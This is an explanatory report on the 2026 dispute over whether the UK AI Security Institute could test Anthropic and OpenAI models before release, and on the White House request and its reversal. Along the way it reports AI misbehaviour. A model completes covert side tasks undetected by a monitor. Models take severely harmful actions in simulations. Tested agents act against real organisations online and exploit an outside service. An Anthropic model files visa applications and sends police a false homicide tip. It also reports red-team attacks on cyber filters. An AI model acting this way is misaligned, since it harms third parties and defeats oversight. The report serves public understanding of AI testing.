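Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged in September that the institute had not received the model but said it kept "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers", according to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026).

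AISI's staff could still use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but they would have learned little about the new model's hacking ability. When Fable 5.1's filters flag a request as cyber-related, most interfaces pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened consistently throughout Anthropic's cyber capability tests, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on them.

Anthropic's own results show why a government would want to test the model without those filters. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 wrote full working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts against known flaws in the Firefox browser, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic called Mythos 5.1's overall cyber abilities the strongest of any model it had released. It kept the model in the lower of its two cyber risk tiers, but wrote that it was getting closer to the higher tier, for models that can carry out whole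 operations without human help.

Mythos 5.1 was also the first Anthropic model to beat Mythos Preview in tests of covert ability. In one test, the model must complete a hidden side task while another model monitors it. Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it.

AISI had a particular reason to examine Mythos 5.1, because Mythos 5 had taken most of the unauthorised actions AISI recorded in July. In Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek. Anthropic warned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour. AISI could not check the improvement independently because it did not have the model.

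### Who tested Mythos 5.1 before launch

Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. In its accounts of outside testing on AI research and cyber safeguards, the system card names four groups:

- METR had access for ten business days and could read the model's reasoning. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 would noticeably speed up researchers' work, but probably could not fully and reliably automate projects lasting several weeks.
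- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests.
- 10a Labs tried more than 6,700 prompts against the same safeguards.
- Gray Swan attacked them with an automated system.

None of the four is a government body, and neither is Frontier Design Group, which ran a biology exercise with Anthropic. Of the four, METR looked at AI research, and the other three tried to get past Fable 5.1's filters. That work does not replace the cyber-range tests that AISI ran on Mythos Preview in the spring.

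The card does not rule out testing of Mythos 5.1 by an American agency. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had given access to comparable US organisations. CAISI would fit that description, but The Next Web does not name it. CAISI's agreements also allow classified testing, which Anthropic would have good reason to leave out of a public document.

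### GPT-6 Astra and the first reports

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had already tested, two days after Mythos 5.1. The testing is the best-documented fact of the month, because OpenAI and AISI both published results and both de Zoete and a Cabinet Office spokesperson referred to it on the record.

By 9 September the Financial Times had reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic had left AISI out. These people described concern inside the British government and AISI. British officials feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, which they saw as falling into line with the Trump administration.

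The official British response was milder. The Cabinet Office spokesperson told the trade publication ITPro that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before. Anthropic did not respond to ITPro's questions, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Neither Anthropic nor the government said whether AISI would get Mythos 5.1 later.

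On 10 September the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 after months of talks. Like Britain, it did not have Mythos 5.1, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web relayed. This looks more like a general restriction on foreign bodies than a measure aimed at Britain, although the evidence covers only two agencies.

### The request becomes public

Both companies launched more models on 22 September. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. Donald Trump and Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, held a bilateral meeting at the United Nations in New York the same day.

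Politico's Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported the White House request on 24 September and identified ONCD as the office that had made it. Reuters described their sources as a person familiar with the matter and a senior US administration official. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg on 25 September.

The senior American official is the most valuable of the three sources because this person defended the request, which an official would have little reason to do if nobody had made it. The official said that the companies were American and that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". The British official's confirmation also helps, but it is unclear whether that official heard about the request from Washington, the companies or colleagues.

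Nobody involved confirmed the request under their own name that week:

- Anthropic declined to comment to Politico.
- OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.
- The White House did not reply to either outlet.
- None of the three immediately answered Reuters.
- Neither company had answered ITPro by the time it published.

### What the White House asked for

News outlets described the terms slightly differently, and the differences affect whether AISI could still test models before release. In Stan's account of the Politico story, the companies were not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. Koopman wrote that they were to give Washington "first look". But The Straits Times, covering the reported reversal in October, described a request not to share new models with AISI "before release".

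If the companies only had to wait for American testing, AISI could have a model as soon as that testing ended, which might be well before launch. If they had to wait for the release, AISI could not test the model beforehand, however quickly the Americans worked.

Stan's version is better supported. It follows Politico, which had spoken to an official who knew about the request, while The Straits Times was relaying a Telegraph story about the policy's withdrawal and may have shortened the terms. Stan's version also fits the official's explanation that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared models with partners, which implies that the sharing would eventually happen.

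It is also unclear which models the request covered. Kelly took it to cover the models launched on 22 September and wrote that AISI would not be granted access to them. The other accounts refer to new models in general. The companies had already launched Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna when Politico published its story, so a request to withhold them could have affected AISI's testing before that date, or its access to versions without the usual safeguards. No official or company has said on the record that either happened.

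The request may have gone to other developers. Politico named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but The Straits Times referred to developers "such as" those two. Google, Microsoft and xAI had signed testing agreements with CAISI in May.

The reports do not say how long the American review would take, or whether CAISI, the NSA or another agency would decide that it was over. It is also unclear whether ONCD put the request in writing.

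### Did the request come before Anthropic withheld the model?

The reports do not date the request, so it is unknown whether it is the reason AISI had not received Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have agreed so far, and Koopman wrote that the company appeared to have already followed the request. Both inferred this from AISI's not having received the model. Anthropic has never said that it withheld the model because ONCD asked.

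Some evidence suggests the request came first. Anthropic was coordinating access with the US government by 1 September, and the American official described the policy as already established. Project Glasswing's partners, who received Mythos 5.1, had needed government approval since July, according to The Next Web. If AISI was not on an approved list, Anthropic might have withheld the model without a separate request about Britain.

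Anthropic could also have had reasons of its own. After AISI disclosed the July incident in its cyber tests, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. It might have hesitated to send AISI its next model with the cyber filters off. But OpenAI gave AISI its next major model even though its GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the same incident. Concern about AISI's security would also not explain why ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1.

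The announcement that only American organisations could have the model is not a complete explanation either. As eWeek pointed out, Anthropic had also restricted Mythos 5 to selected US organisations, yet AISI was allowed to test it. Either what the US government wanted or how Anthropic treated AISI must have changed over the summer.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before 3 September, which makes the timing of the request harder to work out. ONCD could have made the request to both companies in August if American testers finished with Astra first, or if OpenAI declined. Otherwise, the request must have come later, at least for OpenAI. The dates on which each government received Astra would help to settle this, but OpenAI and the two governments have not published them.

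There is strong evidence that the US government influenced who could have Mythos 5.1 at its launch. It is plausible but unproven that, by then, ONCD had specifically asked Anthropic to keep the model from AISI.

### Which models each institute had before release

The table covers the main OpenAI and Anthropic releases discussed in connection with AISI between April and September 2026. The words in brackets give the basis for each answer.

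| Model | Release | AISI had it before release? | CAISI had it before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April, selected organisations | Yes (AISI) | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5 | By early May | Unclear | Unclear |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Yes, for tests of Fable 5's safeguards (Anthropic) | Probably (unnamed people said Commerce Department agencies had tested Fable 5) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June, limited preview | Unclear; AISI was testing it by late July | Unclear, though the US government reviewed it |
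| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No for Mythos 5.1 (AISI's director) | Possibly (the Financial Times reported access for comparable US organisations) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes (OpenAI, AISI and the Cabinet Office) | Unclear |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Unclear | Unclear |

The American column is mostly blank because CAISI rarely names the American models it tests. It had working agreements with both companies throughout, and Axios reported that a spokesperson called the agreements "ongoing" in May. CAISI may well have tested every model in the table, but an agreement does not prove that a company handed over a particular model, and other parts of the government also run tests.

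### "Every new frontier model"

The senior official said the policy had been for the US to review every new frontier model first. This claim cannot be fully checked, but events in 2026 make it hard to accept as stated.

The policy can't have been old. The June request on GPT-5.6 was the first of its kind, according to Axios. It concerned customers in general and did not mention AISI, so officials may have quietly asked for first access to earlier models. Some of them wanted first access in the spring, while they were working on the executive order. But on 26 June OpenAI's executives told reporters that the voluntary framework for sharing models with the government did not exist yet, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. If there was a policy by then, OpenAI, one of the two companies it mostly concerned, did not recognise it as settled.

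Anthropic's June models don't fit the official's statement well either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company planned to give Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers and to deploy it in collaboration with the US government. By then, American officials and AISI had both tried to break Fable 5's safeguards. Nothing Anthropic published indicates that AISI had to wait for the Americans to finish. The export controls that Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported three days after the launch went much further than a request for the first look, but British testers had access before the controls were imposed.

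The word "every" is also too broad, because the administration's planned review left out open models, as TechCentral.ie reported in August.

The statement also seems to conflict with the White House's denial in July, reported by Quartz, that it approves releases. Both could be true if the policy was a standing request that companies were free to refuse.

A narrower version of the claim could be true. From about July, officials may have expected American agencies to see each new closed model from OpenAI and Anthropic before any foreign government did. GPT-6 Astra fits this version if the Americans tested it first. There is no public evidence that such a rule applied to the models of early 2026.

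### Was Mythos 5.1 the first exclusion?

The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. That is too strong, because Google has said that AISI received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release in March 2025. The newspaper could still be right if it meant the first deliberate refusal, since nobody has reported that Google refused a British request.

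ITPro made the smaller claim that this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of Anthropic's models. It cited Mythos 5 in April as an example of earlier access, but apparently meant Mythos Preview, since Mythos 5 did not come out until June. The claim fits what is known about Anthropic's most powerful models. But the company released several others in 2026, including Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5, and neither Anthropic nor AISI has published a complete list of which models AISI received.

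Kelly then counted the 22 September launch as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. That count depends on his reading of the request, and Anthropic had not confirmed it.

Mythos 5.1 seems to be the first model known to have missed British pre-release testing while the US government was involved in deciding who could have it. Google's delay in 2025 was apparently its own choice.

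### How waiting for the American review uses up time

The request's effect on AISI depends on how long before launch a developer gives a model to the US government and how long the American review takes. If AISI has to wait for the review to end, it has only the remaining days before launch for its own tests, and no time at all if the review lasts until launch or longer.

These two examples are illustrations, since no government or company has published the real figures:

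| | Handed over before launch (N) | American review (R) | Left for Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration A | 30 days | 20 days | 10 days |
| Illustration B | 30 days | 30 days | None |

Thirty days is a natural figure to try because it is the June order's maximum.

In illustration A, AISI could probably finish its light, automated tests and might manage a quick version of its standard ones, but it would probably not have time for elevated testing. METR had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 and did only a preliminary assessment of one kind of risk.

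Britain's ten days could also shrink, because any overrun in the American review would come out of them. An overrun of five days would cut them in half. AISI would have no control over this and might get little warning, which would make it hard to book outside experts or prepare human trials. If AISI found a problem near the end, the developer would have hardly any time to fix it before launch.

A developer could protect AISI's testing time by handing the model over earlier. It would have to deliver the model 44 days before launch to leave Britain 14 days after a 30-day American review. The model might not be finished by then, a problem the two institutes had with o1 in 2024. The developer could instead postpone the launch by two weeks, but that would put it at a disadvantage when competitors are releasing models within days of each other.

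Testing at the same time would avoid the problem. If AISI and the American agencies both received the model 30 days before launch, each could test for the full 30 days, as long as the developer had the staff to support two groups of testers. The institutes worked this way on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. By waiting its turn, Britain therefore loses 20 days of testing in illustration A and all 30 in illustration B. The wait gives the White House a chance to find security problems before anyone abroad receives a copy of the model or access to it.

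AISI could partly avoid the delay by doing most of its work on a proxy, a similar earlier version of the model. This would help only if the White House did not count the proxy as a new model, and that is unclear from the reported terms.

The calculation also assumes that AISI can catch up after launch. After an ordinary public release, AISI can at least start by testing the version customers get. Mythos 5.1 had no customer version with its cyber abilities intact, so AISI had to keep waiting after launch for Anthropic and the US government to agree to give foreign partners access.

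## Whether the request broke earlier commitments, and the arguments over it

The September request broke no published agreement between the two governments, but it went against how British and American testers had worked since 2024 and what a minister had told Parliament about AISI's access. None of the earlier commitments legally bound the White House, OpenAI or Anthropic.

| Earlier commitment | Conflict with its words? | Conflict with established practice? | Legal force |
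|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 memorandum | No | Yes, the institutes had tested unreleased models at the same time | None |
| Companies' agreements with CAISI | No sign of one | No, CAISI kept its access | Not legally binding |
| Companies' arrangements with AISI | Unclear | Yes, especially for Anthropic | Voluntary |
| Technology Prosperity Deal | No | Too little practice to judge | None |
| Companies' public promises | Possibly, with the 2023 promise of "early or priority access" | Yes for Mythos 5.1, no for GPT-6 Astra | None |

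### The 2024 memorandum

The UK government's published summary lists what the two institutes intended to do together, and nothing on the list concerns who tests first. The request comes closest to conflicting with the plan for a shared approach to evaluating models. Michelle Donelan told the UK Parliament in 2024 that the memorandum would allow an "interoperable programme of work". Making one institute wait does not contradict that wording, because the two can use compatible methods at different times. But compatible tests are most useful when both institutes can run them on the same model and compare the results before launch.

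In practice, the institutes had not tested models in a fixed order. AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and passed its results to the Americans, and later that year the two institutes tested two unreleased models in parallel. The White House now wanted American agencies to always test first. An American official could fairly reply that the memorandum promised only one joint test, on a publicly available model, and that the institutes had long since done more than it required.

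British officials had some reason to expect better treatment. The US Department of Commerce had said in 2024 that the US and UK institutes would work together "seamlessly", which is hard to reconcile with the White House asking companies to withhold models from the UK one.

### The companies' agreements with each institute

OpenAI's and Anthropic's agreements with CAISI gave it access to major new models, and the request did not affect that access. In 2024 NIST did not claim a right to test first. The companies and CAISI had updated the agreements by May 2026, according to Axios. Nobody has disclosed a clause on foreign testers, and if the updates included one, ONCD would have had less need to make a separate request.

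Less is known about the companies' terms with AISI. Stan describes the access as voluntary, and Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* uses the same word for OpenAI and Anthropic's work with both institutes in 2025. If the access was voluntary, either company could stop providing it without breaking a contract. If an unpublished agreement did promise AISI each new model, a company that withheld one would have broken that agreement, and the White House would only have encouraged the breach.

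There is stronger evidence that testing before launch was an established practice. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had tested Mythos and Fable before launch, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*. On 8 July Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament that AISI was getting pre-deployment access to recent "core" frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than eight weeks later.

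Narayan's evidence covered three companies and left out xAI, Meta and Microsoft, but it was unusually open. In January an MP or peer noted that Google DeepMind had given AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan replied that the government did not give "a running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). When a company withheld a model, that policy made it harder for Britain to show how regular its access had been.

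### The Technology Prosperity Deal

The request became public almost exactly a year after the two governments signed this deal. One aim of the deal's clause on the institutes is to better understand the most advanced models. The request worked against that aim, because AISI cannot study a model it does not have. But the request did not contradict the text, which gives neither institute a right to any model.

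The deal was also a weak basis for a complaint, because it was not binding and the US had paused it in December 2025. A British official who relied on it would first have had to show that this part was in effect.

### What the companies had promised in public

Rishi Sunak said in 2023 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would give "early or priority access" to their models. Because the promise was for one or the other, a company that gave AISI a model after the American tests but before launch could still say the access was early, though it would no longer be giving Britain priority. Anthropic gave AISI neither kind of access to Mythos 5.1, while OpenAI kept the promise with GPT-6 Astra.

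Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised in February 2025 to keep working closely with AISI on evaluating models. Leaving AISI out of one launch does not clearly break that promise, and the British government said in September 2026 that the cooperation was continuing. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies signed at Seoul in 2024, mainly cover assessing severe risks and setting limits on them. On outside testing, companies agreed only to explain how, if at all, outside bodies such as governments take part. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.1 names several outside testers, but the company has not explained why AISI was not among them.

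The White House had made none of these promises. Its request meant the companies had to choose between complying and keeping their own assurances to Britain.

### The American case on security

The senior official who spoke to Politico said the White House wanted US systems to be secure before the companies shared new models with partners. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws in the spring. If a newer model can find more, American organisations need time to fix them before other people can use the model to look for the same flaws. Anthropic had used this reasoning in April, when it gave Mythos Preview to only a few dozen organisations.

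This is a good argument for delaying a general release, but a weaker one for withholding a model from a government tester. A release gives the model to anyone who signs up, including criminals, while testing access goes to a small number of AISI staff. They use the model through an interface that the developer controls and can shut off, and they don't receive the model weights. Delaying their work by a few weeks does little to protect an American bank or power company. It may leave American systems less secure, because AISI reports the weaknesses it finds to the developer.

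There are two better arguments for caution, though the official made neither in the remarks Stan and Kelly quote. Testers often receive a version without safeguards, which is more dangerous if misused than the one customers get. AISI also shares some findings with Britain's national security agencies, so a foreign government could learn of a flaw in American software before its makers had fixed it. Allies regularly share such secrets, but usually under agreed rules.

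Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies' defences would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models, according to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). If he is right, a hostile state's best target is the developer, which holds the weights, and denying AISI access to the interface does not prevent that theft.

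The administration also did not say how a company would know when American systems were secure enough for sharing to begin. Critics had complained about this approach since June. *White House will ad hoc decide who can individually access*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticized officials for choosing who could use each model in an "opaque ad hoc manner" and expressed hope for "a predictable and formal set of procedures". A published rule with a time limit would have addressed much of the security concern and let AISI plan its tests.

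### AISI's record with sensitive models

AISI tested Mythos Preview while Anthropic was limiting it to selected organisations, and published scores and general descriptions of the model's attacks. The September coverage includes no case of AISI leaking a model or a company's secrets.

AISI's record on containing models during tests is worse. In July, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the open internet, and AISI admitted that its mistakes had contributed. American officials could reasonably have cited this as a reason to withhold the next model until AISI had tightened its controls.

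No official quoted on the request linked it to AISI's incident. Reuters wrote that the White House was weighing the cyber risks of more capable models after a series of incidents, but did not say that those incidents caused the request. Two weeks before Politico's report, eWeek described AISI's incident in an article on Anthropic's decision and asked why Mythos 5.1 had been treated differently from Mythos 5, but did not claim that the incident was the reason. There is therefore no basis for saying that the incident led to the request.

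Applying that test to Britain alone would also have been odd. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed similar failures that summer. On 6 August Meta disclosed another, in which a mistake by the security firm Irregular let a Meta model reach the internet and exploit a flaw in an outside service, eWeek reported, citing the Associated Press. OpenAI still published Irregular's results on GPT-6 Astra a month later.

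### "Because they're American companies"

The official's other reason was that the companies are American. This has some support in the Bletchley statement, which gave the US the main responsibility for testing American models. But that responsibility does not require American testers to test them first.

By the summer of 2026 the administration was applying the nationality argument widely. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the White House was blocking allies from the most powerful models and criticising Europe for lacking a strong AI industry. Axios wrote that the White House now judged its partners by how they could help the US win the AI race, and that shared values and security interests were no longer enough. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* suggested that the June export controls might be only the beginning of a shift towards treating AI development as a security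 matter.

After the Commerce Department cut off foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, Keir Starmer's government spent a weekend lobbying for a British exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. British officials who still expected AISI to keep its access to models in September were relying more on the companies' past practice than on any sign of favour from Washington.

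Donald Trump has objected more bluntly to foreign involvement, arguing that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). That description fits AISI poorly, because it belongs to one national government and cannot order a developer to change or delay anything. Butcher notes that Trump has also argued that American developers should largely police themselves, which is hard to reconcile with telling them which testers they may use.

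### Reactions before the request was public

On 10 September, The Next Web quoted four commentators responding to the Financial Times's report that Anthropic had not given AISI Mythos 5.1. Their comments are often relevant to the argument over the White House request, but the commentators did not yet know about it; Politico's report came two weeks later.

Keegan McBride, who directs science, technology and AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, thought Britain should have expected the request. McBride wrote on LinkedIn that the report was "just the start of what is to come" and that a British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". As The Next Web describes the argument, Washington increasingly treats its AI lead as a security asset, so a British-led group of institutes that depends on early access to American models could look like an attempt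 to govern American technology from abroad.

Politico's report made McBride's reading of Washington look prescient, but the conclusion about AISI goes further than the evidence. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only days before, and much of its work does not need early access. It can download open models and, if the developer cooperates, study closed ones after launch. Without early access, it would lose the part of its work that gives it the most influence. AISI needed Anthropic's help to evaluate Mythos Preview, for example, and in April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said "many other countries" wanted to learn from AISI after that evaluation, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

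Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more worried about safety than about Britain's position. He called the decision a "worrying precedent" on X and said AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI. The budgets support this, since AISI's is about eight times as large, and Bloomberg has called AISI the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Stan. AISI also publishes far more about American models than CAISI does. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, described its trends report as the most robust public evidence from any government body on the pace of AI progress.

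But CAISI is only part of the American effort. The June order gave the leading role in cyber testing to the National Security Agency, which has far more resources than either institute. Comparing AISI with CAISI therefore can't show that the American government as a whole is less able to test a model for hacking ability. Brundage's point better supports having several testers, because AISI and CAISI used different tests in 2024 and each found things the other had not looked for.

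Olson (2026), in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills*, argued in May that AI badly needed government oversight and that Britain should take the lead because it was better placed than the US to provide it. The events of September showed that this would be difficult because the companies are in the US, even though Britain may have the stronger institute.

Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech, writing on X that Britain might get earlier access to American software if it were not "the global leader in censorship". American frustration with Britain's online safety rules had earlier contributed to the pause in the technology deal. But nobody has reported that speech rules were a reason for the request, and AISI has said since 2025 that it does not work on freedom of speech. Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5.1 to American organisations,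 which excluded other countries regardless of their speech laws.

The Next Web suggested waiting for Anthropic's next frontier model. If AISI received it before release, Mythos 5.1 would look like an exception. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, but neither the company nor AISI has said whether British testers had it beforehand.

### Voluntary or compulsory testing

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, argued on X that Anthropic's decision showed why governments should make independent safety testing mandatory. Newton-Rex wrote that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth".

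Others had made similar demands that summer. In the June House of Lords debate, a peer said AISI had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before launch, including some that could give users instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have the legal power to delay or prevent a launch in Britain. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, a UK parliamentary committee asked the government whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

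These proposals would give AISI two separate powers, one to obtain a model and one to stop a release. AISI had already tested the model in the peer's example, so a right of access would have changed nothing in that case. AISI did not have Mythos 5.1, and a power to block launches would have been hard to use without test results.

The governing Labour Party had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Ritchie argued in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the case for such regulation had rested largely on predictions in 2024, and that Mythos had since made the danger real. Narayan defended the voluntary system in July but told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach.

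The best argument for voluntary testing is the quality of the access it has produced. In 2025, for example, OpenAI gave AISI internal policies and models without safeguards. A company acting under a legal duty might hand over only the minimum and have its lawyers handle the rest. Narayan could also point out that the three leading developers were already cooperating, so a law would have added little. That second point became much weaker when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without British testing.

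A British law would not have guaranteed access to Mythos 5.1 either. If it applied only to products on sale in Britain, Anthropic could have replied that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations. A better-drafted law could have covered the underlying model, which Anthropic was also selling to the public as Fable 5.1. eWeek noted in August that lawmakers would also have to decide whether testing covers just the base model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access.

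The effect of legislation would also depend on how the American government made its demand. A company facing an informal White House request could cite a British legal duty as its reason for declining. It could not cite that duty against an export control order, because obeying British law would then mean breaking American law, and it might respond by withdrawing the product from Britain. Legislation would therefore have protected AISI against the kind of informal request reported in September, but not against an export control order like the one Washington used in June.

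### The British government's response

British officials avoided publicly criticising Anthropic or the White House. The fullest statement came from a Cabinet Office spokesperson, who spoke to ITPro on 9 September, before the request was known. The spokesperson said that no country could deal with AI's risks alone, and that Britain would "continue to test the most advanced models" and base its policies on the evidence.

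Britain could not keep that promise by itself, and it already lacked access to at least one of the most advanced models. The statement addressed this by naming Anthropic as a continuing partner and citing the tests of GPT-6 Astra. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, was equally conciliatory about not having received Mythos 5.1.

Officials were more worried in private than in public, according to the Financial Times' sources. They had reason to be careful in public, because AISI needed the companies' goodwill to get the next model, and an open quarrel with Washington could have made the companies more reluctant to help.

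Prime Minister Andy Burnham made the disagreement clearer without mentioning the request. Burnham pledged at the United Nations to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue common international safety standards, according to Butcher. Meanwhile, ministers were privately lobbying to restore AISI's access.

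## The October reversal and British access since then

On 11 October 2026 the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the September request, 17 days after Politico made it public. American developers could again give AISI early access to their models without getting into trouble with the Trump administration, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times. Reuters cited only the Telegraph.

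### What the Telegraph reported

Summaries of the Telegraph's article differ on which companies the reversal covered. Reuters mentioned developers "such as OpenAI and Anthropic", while Butcher wrote that the administration had reinstated AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico did not name Google DeepMind in September. The request may have reached Google too, or the Telegraph may have listed the three companies that usually gave AISI early access.

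"Reinstated" may also be the wrong word for OpenAI, because the restriction the White House lifted may never have taken effect there. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its launch in early September, and there is no confirmed case of OpenAI withholding a model from British testers.

Butcher also wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies in September to stop sharing models, and that this led Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. In earlier reports, this link was only an inference. Anthropic had released the model on 1 September, so Butcher may have used the date of Politico's story as the date of the request. "Ordered" is stronger than Reuters' wording, and no report describes a legal order about AISI.

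The Telegraph credited the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, whom the government had promoted to AI minister in July. That month, the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, had warned that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms. In the summary, Butcher doesn't say whom Narayan lobbied or whether Britain offered anything in return.

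British lobbying is a plausible explanation for the reversal, although it had failed in June, when Keir Starmer's government asked for an exemption from the export controls on Anthropic's models. Unlike those controls, the September request was informal, so the White House could drop it without publishing anything or admitting a mistake. But British ministers had an obvious interest in taking credit, and American officials may have had their own reasons for dropping it.

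Neither summary quotes anyone confirming the reversal. Representatives for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters. The reversal is therefore less well supported than the request, which an American official had defended to Politico and a British official had confirmed to Bloomberg.

### Did the US keep the right to test first?

Reuters and Butcher both describe the White House as withdrawing its objection, and neither mentions a written arrangement replacing the request. Developers were then free to give AISI their models but had no new duty to do so, and the White House could make the same request again without breaking any agreement.

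It is also unclear whether American agencies still expected to test models first. Reuters mentions only an objection to sharing models before release. The White House could have dropped that objection and still wanted AISI to wait for the American tests to finish. If it no longer wanted AISI to wait, the two countries could test at the same time, as they did in 2024.

The published rules don't answer the question. Neither summary of the Telegraph article mentions a change to the June order, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the White House had still not published its August framework in September.

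### The accord with AI companies

The reversal came within weeks of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The accord's name reflects an executive order Trump signed the same day, telling federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, described the two-page accord as asking companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

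- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the auditors

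The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but the accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also described the terms as an instruction to the companies to "police yourselves".

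The external auditor's role overlaps with AISI's testing of companies' safeguards. But a company can meet this part of the accord by hiring a private auditor, and Mascellino's account of the terms includes no role for foreign governments. AISI also uses its cyber ranges to measure what a model can do with its safeguards off, which an auditor of a company's controls would not have to do.

On 3 December the leaders of Trump's AI task force and the companies set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reported that the companies were to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Semafor described the accord as nonbinding. The companies could meet this deadline without giving AISI access to any model.

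### The task force and its statement on incidents

Trump announced the task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, director of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon.

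Five days later Anthropic told the task force about several incidents it had discovered in late September. During testing, one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, one in May and 19 in August. A State Department official said the department had processed none of them and that nobody had hacked its systems. Philadelphia police said an Anthropic model had sent them a false tip about a homicide.

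The task force responded with a statement, which Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, published in full. It told AI companies to:

- disclose incidents involving their models immediately
- repair any harm and work with the owners of the affected systems to prevent a repeat
- cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement
- put "concrete safeguards" in place

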